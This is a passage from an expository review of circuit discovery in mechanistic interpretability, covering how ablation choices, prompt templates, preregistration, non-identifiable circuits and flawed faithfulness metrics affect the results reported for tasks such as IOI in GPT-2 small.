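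Gelman and Loken add that forking paths matter much less when effects are large and measurements are precise. Prompts for tasks like IOI are plentiful, and with enough of them each of the 216 pipelines will give a stable answer. But the answers may still disagree, because a pipeline with zero ablation measures a different quantity from one with mean ablation. Neither a larger sample nor a Bonferroni correction can resolve that disagreement.

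### How far the score moves

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured this disagreement on published circuits. They break an ablation down into six choices:

- how finely to divide the network (layers, heads, neurons)
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
- what value to substitute
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at positions outside the circuit
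- whether to corrupt a clean run or to restore clean signals in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on its complement

Researchers also choose the metric. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, including those by Wang and colleagues and Conmy and colleagues, and found that no two used the same combination of choices.

Miller and colleagues then rescored the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had kept the circuit's heads at particular token positions, replaced all the others with their means, and recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. The median was well over 100% for edge ablation at specific token positions, even though this combination comes closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit. Resampling gave lower scores than means did, but the difference was statistically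 significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name.

Even small details of the calculation changed the circuit's score. The circuit scored higher on sentences that begin "When John and Mary" than on those that begin "When Mary and John", with John as the giver in both. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means, and it depended on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and the second gives substantially higher scores on their circuit.

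Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts. Wu and colleagues later offered a more benign explanation, that extreme scores tend to occur where the full model rates the two answers almost equally and the calculation therefore divides by a number close to zero. They recommend averaging before dividing. This accounts well for the outliers, but Miller and colleagues also found that scores for the middle half of the prompts could span as much as 50 percentage points, and small denominators may not explain all of that spread.

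Miller and colleagues did the same with two other circuits. One completes Python documentation in a small attention-only transformer. The researchers who found it had tested it by resampling nodes. When Miller and colleagues tested it by edges instead, it scored much better with mean ablation than with resampling, so the original researchers might have trusted it more or less depending on which method they used. Restricting the test to the token positions named in the circuit lowered the scores considerably, which suggests that the model does relevant computation at other positions.

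The other circuit, in the language model Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation of the whole model lowers accuracy to about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. Resampling lowers it to 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and the substituted signals carry that wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. Its discoverers only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this result does not refute them.

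A compiled network shows most clearly why the choice of ablation matters. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a Tracr model that outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The only information the model uses from one of its edges is each character's position. The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with the same position from another prompt and so changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the reference circuit appropriate to resampling, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly. ACDC's poor performance with corrupted values, described earlier, was therefore due to the reference circuit and not to the search.

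Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task. With mean ablation, an IOI circuit only has to choose the right name, but with zero ablation it also has to establish that a name should come next. On this view, the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation and the metric. Some choices are still better than others. Miller and colleagues hold that a researcher who describes a circuit as a set of edges at particular positions should test it by ablating edges at those positions.

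### Newer models and finer units

Work since 2024 has found the same sensitivity in some newer models, but not all. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a way to train a model further so that a behaviour depends on a more concentrated circuit. It uses resampling throughout but also reports results under mean ablation. With mean ablation, circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

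By contrast, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found that the type of ablation made no difference. It studies off-by-one addition, where a model must add one to the answer of every sum. Ablating a group of attention heads made the model revert completely to ordinary addition, whether their outputs were replaced with zero, a mean or a value specific to each prompt. This experiment ablated only a few heads and left the rest of the model intact, whereas a faithfulness test usually ablates nearly everything. The two results are compatible if, as *Circuit Condensation* suggests, the type of ablation matters more when more edges are ablated.

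The granularity at which a circuit is tested can matter even more. Many studies find a circuit of edges but test it with every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

The unit of analysis can also reverse a conclusion. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for six tasks in five models, once with heads and whole MLPs as the units and once with individual MLP neurons. With EAP-IG scores, they obtained the following:

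- For heads and whole MLPs, a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit consisted of components that recurred in at least half of the prompts. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit.
- For neurons, the corresponding median was 3.9%, but ablating a task's own circuit did far more damage than ablating another's.

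A researcher working with whole components would conclude that these tasks share one general-purpose circuit, while one working with neurons would conclude that each task has its own. The scoring method also mattered. For a single task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching had an average IoU of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. The choice of ablation mattered less here, since the conclusions held when Li and Subramani replaced zero ablation with mean ablation.

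### Different phrasings, different circuits

The choice of templates raises the question of what counts as a task. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for subject–verb agreement, written in many templates, and used their method CEAP to find a circuit for each prompt. The prompts included "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". They set the circuit size so that the circuits came within 20% of the full model's behaviour on average.

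In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template for IOI and Greater-Than, and in a second model, Pythia-160M. The IOI result for GPT-2 small is harder to interpret because even circuits with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the graph, missed the 20% target.

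Most studies average edge scores over prompts from several templates. If the model uses different circuits for different templates, the result is a mixture that depends on how many prompts come from each template. A researcher who drops a template because the circuit fails on it may therefore get a different circuit.

Wu and colleagues argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways and a new phrasing may use new edges. They regard this as a shortcoming of the models, because a person can solve all these prompts with one algorithm and a model that uses several is doing redundant work. They also tested sparse models, which are trained to have few non-zero weights, and found that these still used different circuits for different templates. As the weights became sparser, the circuits for different templates overlapped more,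 but so did the circuits for unrelated tasks. For one of the two tasks tested, the two increases were comparable.

The researchers may also have defined the task too broadly. "Subject–verb agreement" is a linguist's category, and a network need not process every case of it in the same way. Wu and colleagues discuss a proposal by Franco and colleagues to look for a separate circuit for each prompt template, and themselves suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This definition would fit the model better, but it risks circularity. If prompts belong to one task because they share a circuit, the claim that the task has a single circuit cannot be false. The definition would need an independent way to tell which prompts use the same circuit, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no principled one exists yet.

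Both readings assume that different circuits mean different computations, but Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for rare and common words had different edges and yet appeared to do the same thing. They call this mismatch phantom specialisation. However, they varied the words and kept the structure of the prompts fixed, and changing the template may have a stronger effect. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the full model gave the correct verb form after "The teachers the parent" a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form. With the circuit found on that prompt, the difference was 0.07, but with the circuit found on the "senators" prompt it was −0.22, so that circuit favoured the wrong form. Wu and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate the point, but its two circuits are clearly not interchangeable.

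### Reporting every pipeline

If several pipelines are defensible, a researcher can run them all and report the full range of results. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), Gelman recommends presenting the whole grid of relevant comparisons, ideally combined in a multilevel model, which estimates all the effects together. He prefers this to preregistering a single comparison or correcting the most extreme one for multiplicity.

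*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied the idea to IOI in GPT-2 small. The study crossed seven choices: the objective used to score edges, the ablation, the corruption, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant and the random seed that selects the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale ran 15,840 pipelines, of which 7,561 returned a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed rule then converted each circuit into a short statement of its size and dominant layers, like one a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

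Two pipelines picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the pipelines, was that the behaviour came from a large circuit mainly in early layers. The next, from 28.5%, was that it came from a small circuit mainly in late layers. Fixing the metric reduced the disagreement to 59.4%, while fixing any other single choice reduced it by at most about three percentage points. Fixing the seed made almost no difference, so sampling noise contributed very little here.

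The headline figure overstates the disagreement about mechanisms, partly because the circuits differed greatly in size. A circuit of 10 edges cannot have an IoU above 0.002 with one of 5,000, however good both are. Pairs at least this unequal make up nearly a quarter of all comparisons, which helps explain why the median IoU was only 0.04. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the disagreement fell, but 27.1% of pairs still differed on which part of the network matters most.

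The mix of metrics was uneven too. The threshold rule rejected 77.9% of the pipelines that measured how well the circuit works alone, but only 0.3% of those that measured comprehensiveness, the damage from removing the circuit. As a result, just over half of the surviving pipelines used comprehensiveness. If Miller and colleagues are right, some of the disagreement between pipelines is legitimate, because pipelines with different ablations test different claims. A grid is most informative when all its pipelines test the same claim, and the researcher has to decide which pipelines those are.

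### Preregistration when experiments are cheap

Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and an analysis plan before collecting data. In Gelman and Loken's notation, it replaces φ(y), analysis choices that depend on the data, with a fixed φ. It has long been required for medical trials, but a circuit experiment can take minutes, so a researcher could easily run it before registering the plan.

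*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) responds to a similar objection about behavioural experiments that use language models as participants. Horton and colleagues had argued that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions of a study on a language model and publish one, whereas the expense of recruiting people limits how many versions anyone can try. In a simulation, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

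Vaccaro's argument is about agents, but its two premises also hold for circuits. Running another pipeline takes little effort, and many pipelines are defensible. Vaccaro contrasts agent experiments with ordinary machine-learning benchmarks, where fixed test sets and standard metrics leave researchers fewer choices. Circuit studies often share tasks such as IOI, but the seven that Miller and colleagues compared had no standard way of scoring a circuit.

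Vaccaro argues that published code lets others reproduce the pipeline a researcher chose but does not show the ones the researcher tried and abandoned. Vaccaro's template therefore requires researchers to disclose their pilot tests. This would not prevent lying, but it would require honest researchers to count the choices they made along the way. The same argument applies to circuit discovery, even though anyone can download GPT-2 and rerun the code.

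The argument for preregistration is weaker for familiar material. Gelman and Loken consider it close to meaningless for public data that researchers have already studied many times, such as election results. IOI in GPT-2 small is much like this, because anyone who writes a plan for it already knows roughly which heads will appear. Gelman and Loken also say they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses in advance. Where new data are easy to obtain, they suggest an open-ended first study followed by a preregistered replication. They cite a team that found a large, significant effect in a study of political attitudes and perception and calculated that a replication had a 99% chance of succeeding. The replication gave p = 0.59. In circuit discovery, the replication could use a task or templates that nobody has examined, and generating the prompts would take little effort.

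Researchers can preregister studies of trained networks. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) reports a preregistered study of the internal features of Gemma, a Google language model, that found the opposite of what was predicted. Mahale registered the entire grid of pipelines, an option Vaccaro also recommends, and drafted two abstracts in advance so that neither outcome could be presented as a surprise. Even so, the registered comparison with random circuits was misleading until Mahale broke it down by circuit size.

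A plan also can't make an unsuitable choice suitable. Committing to zero ablation prevents a researcher from switching to mean ablation after a poor result, but the IOI circuit will still have to include whatever components GPT-2 uses to predict that a name comes next.

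## Several circuits that pass the same test

A researcher who fixes every choice in advance and has plenty of prompts may still find several very different circuits that pass the same test equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call this problem non-identifiability, a term they borrow from statistics, where a model is identifiable if only one set of parameters fits the data.

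Two explanations can differ without conflicting, as when one describes a network neuron by neuron and another layer by layer. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

Several circuits may pass one test for different reasons:

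- Underspecification is a weakness of the test. If the test asks only whether "Mary" scores above "John", it accepts a circuit that prefers "Mary" by 3.5 logits and another that prefers her by 0.1. A stricter test would separate them.
- Overdetermination is a property of the network. Two heads may each send enough signal to produce "Mary", and both may do so every time the network runs. A stricter test would not remove this redundancy.
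- Backup components contribute little until something else fails. The heads that took over when Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers in GPT-2 small are the standard example.

Overdetermination is a problem for any method that tests one edge at a time. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that interventions systematically miss causes that act alongside similar ones. Suppose heads A and B each suffice to produce "Mary". EAP scores each head's edges while the other head is intact, so it may give all of them scores near zero and drop both heads. ACDC would cut whichever head it tested first, because the other still suffices, and would then have to keep the other. The circuit it found would therefore depend on the order of testing, though either circuit would be faithful.

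Backup heads and overdetermining heads can produce the same results if one looks only at the network's output. A researcher can tell them apart by recording head B's signal before and after ablating head A. The signal changes if B is a backup head and stays the same if B is an overdetermining head.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network small enough for a program to check every circuit in it. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it computes XOR, the function from the earlier toy example. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 perfect circuits, meaning circuits that gave the right answer on all the validation data.

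A circuit shows where the computation happens, but a full explanation also includes the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues looked for one by assigning a logic gate to each neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both its inputs are 0, 0.4 when only the second is 1, 0.5 when only the first is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. Which gate it implements depends on the cut-off chosen for counting the neuron as "on". A cut-off of 0.2 makes it an OR gate, 0.7 makes it an AND gate, and 0.45 makes it a copy of the first input. All three readings fit the activations. Choices for different neurons can be combined as long as the labels remain consistent between layers, and the 85 circuits had 535.8 valid interpretations each on average, or 45,543 altogether.

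Starting from candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that implement them did not single out one explanation either. A network can compute XOR as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse". To check whether a network follows a given algorithm, researchers replace one of the algorithm's intermediate values with its value on another input, make the matching replacement in the neurons, and see whether the two outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to groups of neurons that passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

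They then repeated the experiment with various logic gates and hidden-layer widths. As the width grew from 2 to 5 neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that begins with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that begins with algorithms. The counts for circuits are lower bounds, because the search skipped any circuit that left out less than about 30% of the network. No network had only one circuit with only one interpretation.

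When networks were trained on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and further gates made no significant difference. Méloux and colleagues had expected a decrease, because a network with more to do should use its neurons more efficiently. A language model is much wider than these networks, which suggests more explanations, but it also performs vastly more tasks, which suggests fewer. The toy results do not predict which effect would be larger.

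The large counts are also a poor measure of how much the explanations differ. Adding a harmless edge to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit, and the enumeration counts both. In the largest network in the study, which distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last layers form a block with only 21 connections. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in that block. Attaching each of these to the intact earlier layers gives 3,209 circuits for the whole network, but they can differ in at most 21 of about 117,000 connections, so any two would have an IoU of almost 1.

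### Pushing circuits apart

Chen and colleagues measured overlap directly, in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP, which sets everything outside the circuit to zero. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. If R is the set of edges already found, E the set of all edges and l_e an adjustable score for edge e, the penalty is

L_overlap(R) = (1/|E|) · Σ_{e∈R} σ(l_e)

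where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that σ(l_e) is close to 1 for edges that the search is inclined to keep. The search then minimises

L = L_fidelity + λ_s · L_sparsity + λ_c · L_complete + λ_o · L_overlap(R)

The first term rewards circuits that perform the task. The sparsity term has the same form as the overlap penalty but sums over every edge, and the completeness term depends on how the complement behaves. The λs set the weight of each term. Edges in R count toward both the sparsity term and the overlap penalty, so they carry a larger penalty than other edges, but the search can still keep them if they are useful enough.

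On IOI, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each ranked the right name above the other on 100% of the prompts, and the complement of each did slightly worse than guessing, at about 46%. The two circuits shared 96 edges, an IoU of 4.1%. Without the penalty, circuits from two runs that differed only in random seed had an IoU of 18.5%. On eight other sets of prompts, most of them about grammatical agreement, the penalised pairs had IoUs between 5.1% and 11.0%, with accuracies above 91%.

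Chen and colleagues describe an overlap of 4.1% as close to chance. But two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, and this pair shares 96, even though the penalty discouraged overlap. The shared edges may also be important. The complement of the smaller circuit contains 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 edges, yet fails at the task. Either the 96 shared edges it lacks are crucial, or some of the roughly 30,000 other edges in the complement interfere.

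Next, they ran the search 20 times with the penalty and 20 times without it.

| | Average edges per circuit | Average accuracy | Edges in all 20 circuits | Edges in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds only | 987 | 99.95% | 20 | 6,560 |
| Overlap penalty | 929 | 99.59% | 11 | 7,382 |

The 20 circuits have only 11 edges in common, but 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly share none, and together they would cover about 14,000 edges. The searches evidently draw on a limited pool of edges and return to a few of them every time. With only those 11 edges kept and everything else set to zero, the model still chose the right name more than 90% of the time. The paper nevertheless takes the small number of shared edges as evidence that the circuits do not converge on a common core.

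### Three edges

Chen and colleagues then searched these 11 edges for the smallest circuit that still performed well, and found one with three edges. It runs from the prompt to the first MLP, from there to the value input of an attention head in one of the last layers (head 10.7), and from that head to the output. On its own, the circuit is 86.7% accurate.

Wang and colleagues had classified head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the names it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, the head's query and key inputs receive nothing from the prompt, so its attention pattern cannot depend on the names and should be spread evenly. The head would then lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once. The circuit probably gets most answers right this way, just by counting names, although Chen and colleagues did not test this. Wang and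 colleagues found that the full model also relies on the repetition, but through a longer chain of heads.

Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is indispensable. Removing any one from the full model leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduces it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. When they excluded all three from the search, DiscoGP could not find a circuit for IOI with accuracy above 80%. It succeeded only after they separated the prompts by the order of the names ("Mary and John … John" or "John and Mary … John") and searched for a separate circuit for each order, which fits the earlier evidence that circuits depend on the template.

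So the claim holds for single edges, and for all three together if one treats IOI as two tasks. For the mixed task that most papers study, the results suggest that DiscoGP's circuits needed a small core, and that the hundreds of edges outside it can be replaced by others.

Chen and colleagues do not describe separate test prompts, so the accuracies may come from the prompts on which DiscoGP trained its masks. Some of the variety among circuits could then be overfitting, which only testing on unseen prompts would reveal. The researchers also say that their circuits are not backups, because the circuits are active when the model runs normally. Their test cannot establish this, because it runs each circuit with the rest of the network set to zero, and components that are normally quiet might behave differently under such severe damage. Settling the question would require measuring the signals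 on each circuit's edges in the intact model.

### Order and names

ACDC and EAP have no random starting point, but Chen and colleagues found that the circuits from both methods also vary. By default, ACDC visits the heads within a layer in numerical order, which is arbitrary because those heads work in parallel. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the order and kept the threshold fixed, ACDC returned circuits with 353 edges on average. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them. With zero ablation, the circuits were larger and only 302 of 6,951 edges appeared in all of them. Average accuracy was 91% with resampling and 88% with zero ablation. We would expect this variation if many edges are interchangeable and ACDC cuts whichever it reaches first.

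The EAP experiment changed only the names in the prompts, for example from John and Mary to Alice and Bob. The circuits changed too, and their average IoU fell as they grew. This is weaker evidence for non-identifiability, because EAP's circuits performed poorly on IOI and so are not several circuits that pass the same test. Changing the names also changes the sample of prompts, so the variation may be sampling error.

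### A counting argument and its limits

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why one should expect faithful circuits with little overlap. It uses the pigeonhole principle, so if there are more circuits than distinguishable outputs, some circuits must have nearly the same output.

If each of 40 edges adds a fixed amount between −1 and 1 to the logit difference on some prompt, and a circuit's output is the sum over its edges, then the outputs of all possible circuits span a range of at most 40. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, such circuits, one for each subset of the edges. Since 4,000 intervals of width 0.01 cover the range, at least one interval must contain 2^40 / 4,000 ≈ 275 million circuits, whose outputs on this prompt differ by no more than 0.01.

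Subsets can give the same output as each other without matching the full model. Suppose the model has 40 edges and each contributes exactly 0.1, so the full model's output is 4. About 138 billion subsets have 20 edges, and they all give an output of 2, but only the full set comes within 0.01 of 4. Subsets that give the same output can also overlap heavily. Two of the 20-edge subsets can share 19 edges, which is an IoU of 0.90.

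The guarantee also weakens rapidly with more prompts. To agree on two prompts, subsets must fall into the same interval on both. There are 4,000² = 16 million combinations of intervals, so at least one combination contains about 68,700 subsets. With three prompts, the guaranteed number is only 18. With four, there are more combinations than subsets, so not even one matching pair is guaranteed.

The proof follows the same lines, with extra steps for accuracy and overlap:

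1. Treat each edge's effect on the logits as a fixed amount on each prompt, so that effects add up, apart from a small error.
2. Divide the possible outputs into bins. If there are more circuits of a given size than bins, two circuits must share a bin.
3. If one bin contains more circuits than could overlap heavily with any single circuit, it must contain a pair with low overlap.
4. Suppose the full model's preferred word leads by a margin γ. A circuit that changes every logit by less than γ/2 will still prefer the same word, and so will have the same accuracy.

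Two circuits in the same bin are close to each other, but the final step requires them to be close to the full model. Chen and colleagues assume they are, so the theorem leaves the same gap as the example with 40 edges.

They also do not check on a real model whether there are enough circuits to guarantee low overlap. For simplicity, the proof counts the whole output of a head or MLP as one edge, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and about 10^47 subsets. If one records a single number per prompt and divides its range into 1,000 intervals, 16 prompts give 10^48 bins, which is more than the number of subsets. Counting all 32,491 edges would extend the guarantee to more prompts, but it would still fail with enough of them.

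Adding up the effects of individual edges is also doubtful, because such approximations work best for small changes and these circuits delete about 97% of the edges. EAP's linear estimates were inaccurate even for single edges.

The bound guarantees nothing, so low-overlap circuits may still be common, but the evidence for them comes only from the experiments.

### Stricter tests

Accuracy on IOI is a lenient criterion, because a circuit passes whenever it puts one name above the other, by any margin. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran Edge Pruning with different random seeds, first with a task-only loss and then with the usual KL divergence. On IOI, the least similar pair of circuits had an IoU of 0.064 under the task loss and 0.340 under KL divergence. Two circuits of equal size with these IoUs would share about 12% and 51% of their edges,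 respectively. The circuits were also larger under KL divergence, averaging 499 edges instead of 320.

Chen and colleagues suggest that KL divergence makes the circuits look more stable by retaining edges that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task. This may be part of the explanation, but a circuit can also score well on the task loss by getting the answer right in a way the model does not. Such circuits are a reason to doubt the test before doubting that there is a single mechanism. Much of the variety therefore seems to come from underspecification. An IoU of 0.340 is still far from 1, so a stricter score reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

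Hanna and colleagues suggest a different remedy. They accept that many circuits may reach a given faithfulness, but expect that one that is also complete "should be relatively unique". They did not test this, but a simple example shows the reasoning. If heads A and B each suffice for the task, a circuit with only A is faithful. Removing A from both the circuit and the full model breaks the circuit but not the model, which still has B, so the circuit was incomplete. A complete circuit has to contain both heads, so there is no longer a choice between them.

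Chen and colleagues call their circuits complete, by which they mean that the model performs near chance without the circuit. Wang and colleagues' original requirement is much stronger: the circuit and the model must behave alike when the same parts of the circuit are removed from both, whichever parts those are. The three-edge circuit fails this requirement. Its edges form a single chain, so removing one disconnects the prompt from the output, while the full model without that edge is still at least 99.8% accurate. Chen and colleagues' results therefore do not refute Hanna and colleagues' suggestion.

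Completeness would be difficult to test. Hanna and colleagues point out that testing it takes a lot of computation and that nobody knows which removals to try. A complete circuit might also be large. If it had to include every edge from Chen and colleagues' 20 penalised circuits, it would contain 23% of the graph. Even a unique circuit would not guarantee a unique algorithm, since a single XOR circuit allowed hundreds of interpretations.

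### Different edges, same function

Two circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in their study of rare and common words, using a task in which the model reads a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and has to continue with D. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they drew three samples of prompts from each of five groups of words, four of different frequency and one mixed, which gave 75 circuits. They scored the circuits on unseen prompts, so overfitting to the search prompts can't explain their results. Nor can the leniency of two-way accuracy, because they counted an answer as correct only if the circuit ranked it first in the entire vocabulary.

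In the largest model, circuits for different word groups had an average IoU of 0.366. Circuits from different samples of the same group averaged only slightly higher, at 0.385, and only 21–27% of the edges appeared in the circuits from all three samples for a group. Yet when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits on prompts from another sample of the same group, average accuracy in each model was between 99.0% and 101.7% of the accuracy on the circuits' own samples.

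The edges common to all five word groups recovered only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy in the largest model, but edges common to at least three groups recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. This suggests caution about Chen and colleagues' count of 11 shared edges. If two edges can replace each other, every circuit may contain one of them while neither appears in all the circuits. The set of edges common to all circuits will then shrink as more circuits are compared, even if they all use the same mechanism.

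Different computations could still produce similar accuracy, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also took the activations at the final position of a prompt with words from one group and inserted them into a run on words from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as it did when the swap was within a group.

They also checked that their method could detect two mechanisms where two exist. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying a word from the prompt or looking up an answer in a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components. Repeated searches for the same rule gave circuits with an average IoU of 0.79, compared with 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Edges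 specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

This is good evidence that different edges do not by themselves show different mechanisms. It covers one family of models and mainly one task, with a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement. The test with two rules used networks built for the purpose. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so the study could have missed circuits that use the same edges at different positions.

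Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of the variation: an unstable search, several equally good subgraphs for one computation, and independent routes within the model. They consider the first two well supported. Their results are also consistent with independent routes, but showing that these exist would require targeted ablations of several circuits. Chen and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish independent routes either, because they compared edges and accuracy, which cannot distinguish several mechanisms from one mechanism with replaceable connections.

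### Whether uniqueness matters

Some philosophers of science hold that an explanation need only serve its purpose. Méloux and colleagues apply this pragmatic view to circuits, suggesting that if an explanation lets people predict or control a network's behaviour, it may not matter that a rival explanation would work equally well. They cite a dispute about a method that locates an algorithm's variables inside a network. Critics objected that the method's interventions might work by activating normally dormant pathways, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied that the method still predicts and controls the network's behaviour. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics are a precedent, since they posit different entities but make the same predictions.

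Méloux and colleagues doubt that people who want a unique explanation can get one by choosing the smallest circuit. Choosing by simplicity did not leave a single explanation in their experiments, and they see little reason to reject a completely different candidate because it has one more node. They think two other approaches are more promising: requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify whatever it leaves out, or combining several kinds of test. They also acknowledge that a unique explanation may be unattainable.

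How much it matters that several circuits pass the same test depends on how the circuit will be used. Any faithful circuit is enough to predict the model's answers on similar prompts. A researcher who claims that the model works in one particular way has to rule out incompatible explanations that fit equally well. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know about alternative routes, even if the known circuit is accurate. In GPT-2 small, for example, cutting any one of the three edges that Chen and colleagues identified would alone have almost no effect on IOI.

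## Faithfulness scores that favour the wrong circuit

A test that many circuits pass can also sometimes rank worse circuits above better ones. An automated method searches for circuits that score well, and researchers then usually report the same score, or a closely related one, as evidence for the circuit. If leaving out something the model relies on raises the score, the search will leave it out, even if nobody intended that. Reinforcement learning researchers call this reward hacking, and the risk applies directly to *MechRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning agents to discover circuits.

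Unlike sampling error, this problem isn't fixed by adding prompts. Suppose the full model's logit for "Mary" is 4 higher than its logit for "John" on every clean prompt, and the two are equal on every corrupted one. Circuit A's logit difference is 7 on half of the clean prompts and 1 on the other half, while circuit B's is 3.6 on all of them. Circuit B behaves much more like the model, but its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9, while A's, averaged over the clean prompts, is 4/4 = 1. With 100 randomly chosen prompts, A gets the higher score about 90% of the time, and with 1,000 it practically always does.

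### Cancellation and small denominators

Circuit A scores well because it overshoots on some prompts by as much as it undershoots on others. Miller and colleagues warn that when a circuit's faithfulness varies widely between prompts, part of its score may come from such cancellation, and they urge researchers to evaluate the worst case as well as the average. KL divergence is never negative, so errors on different prompts cannot cancel. ACDC and Edge Pruning avoid the problem because they minimise KL divergence, but a search based on the average logit difference does not.

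Computing a score for each prompt before averaging does not help by itself, since A's scores of 175% and 25% also average to 100%. One has to take the distance from 100% on each prompt, which is 75 points for A and 10 for B. But single-prompt scores can exaggerate small errors when the model's own preference is weak. If the model's preference for "Mary" is only 0.05 logits and the circuit's is 1.05, the circuit scores 2,100% although it is off by 1 logit. On a prompt where the model's preference is 5 logits and the circuit's is 3, the score is 60%, much closer to 100%, even though the circuit is off by 2 logits.

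Wu and colleagues attribute most of the extreme scores on single prompts to this effect. They measured unfaithfulness, |1 − faithfulness|, on prompts for subject–verb agreement, and found a separate circuit for each prompt to rule out averaging over other prompts as the cause. Most prompts of one template scored well, but one had an unfaithfulness of 20. On that prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, while some larger circuits reached about 80, even though adding edges should bring a circuit closer to the model. Wu and colleagues explain that a small circuit can match the model on one prompt by coincidence, just as two very different curves can cross at a point.

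When Wu and colleagues measured the gap between circuit and model without dividing by the model's effect, the pattern reversed, and the gap tended to be larger on prompts where that effect was larger. The tiny denominators therefore account for most of the extreme values, but they are not the whole explanation. The team also found that on prompts where the model's effect is small, the most important edges contribute much less than usual, while the many minor ones contribute about the same amount. So a circuit of fixed size does miss a larger share of the behaviour on these prompts, even if the loss is small in absolute terms.

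Their remedy is to average before dividing, which gives near-ties little weight. They add that this suits the way methods choose edges, since a search that averages edge scores over prompts already targets the average effect. But the same calculation gave circuit A its perfect score, and a search can most easily exploit a weakness in a score when the score matches the search's objective. Adding up the absolute gaps on all prompts and dividing by the model's total effect would avoid both problems. Circuit A would then be off by 75% and B by 10%, and the near-tie would add only 1 logit to the total gap.

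### Leaving out what opposes the answer

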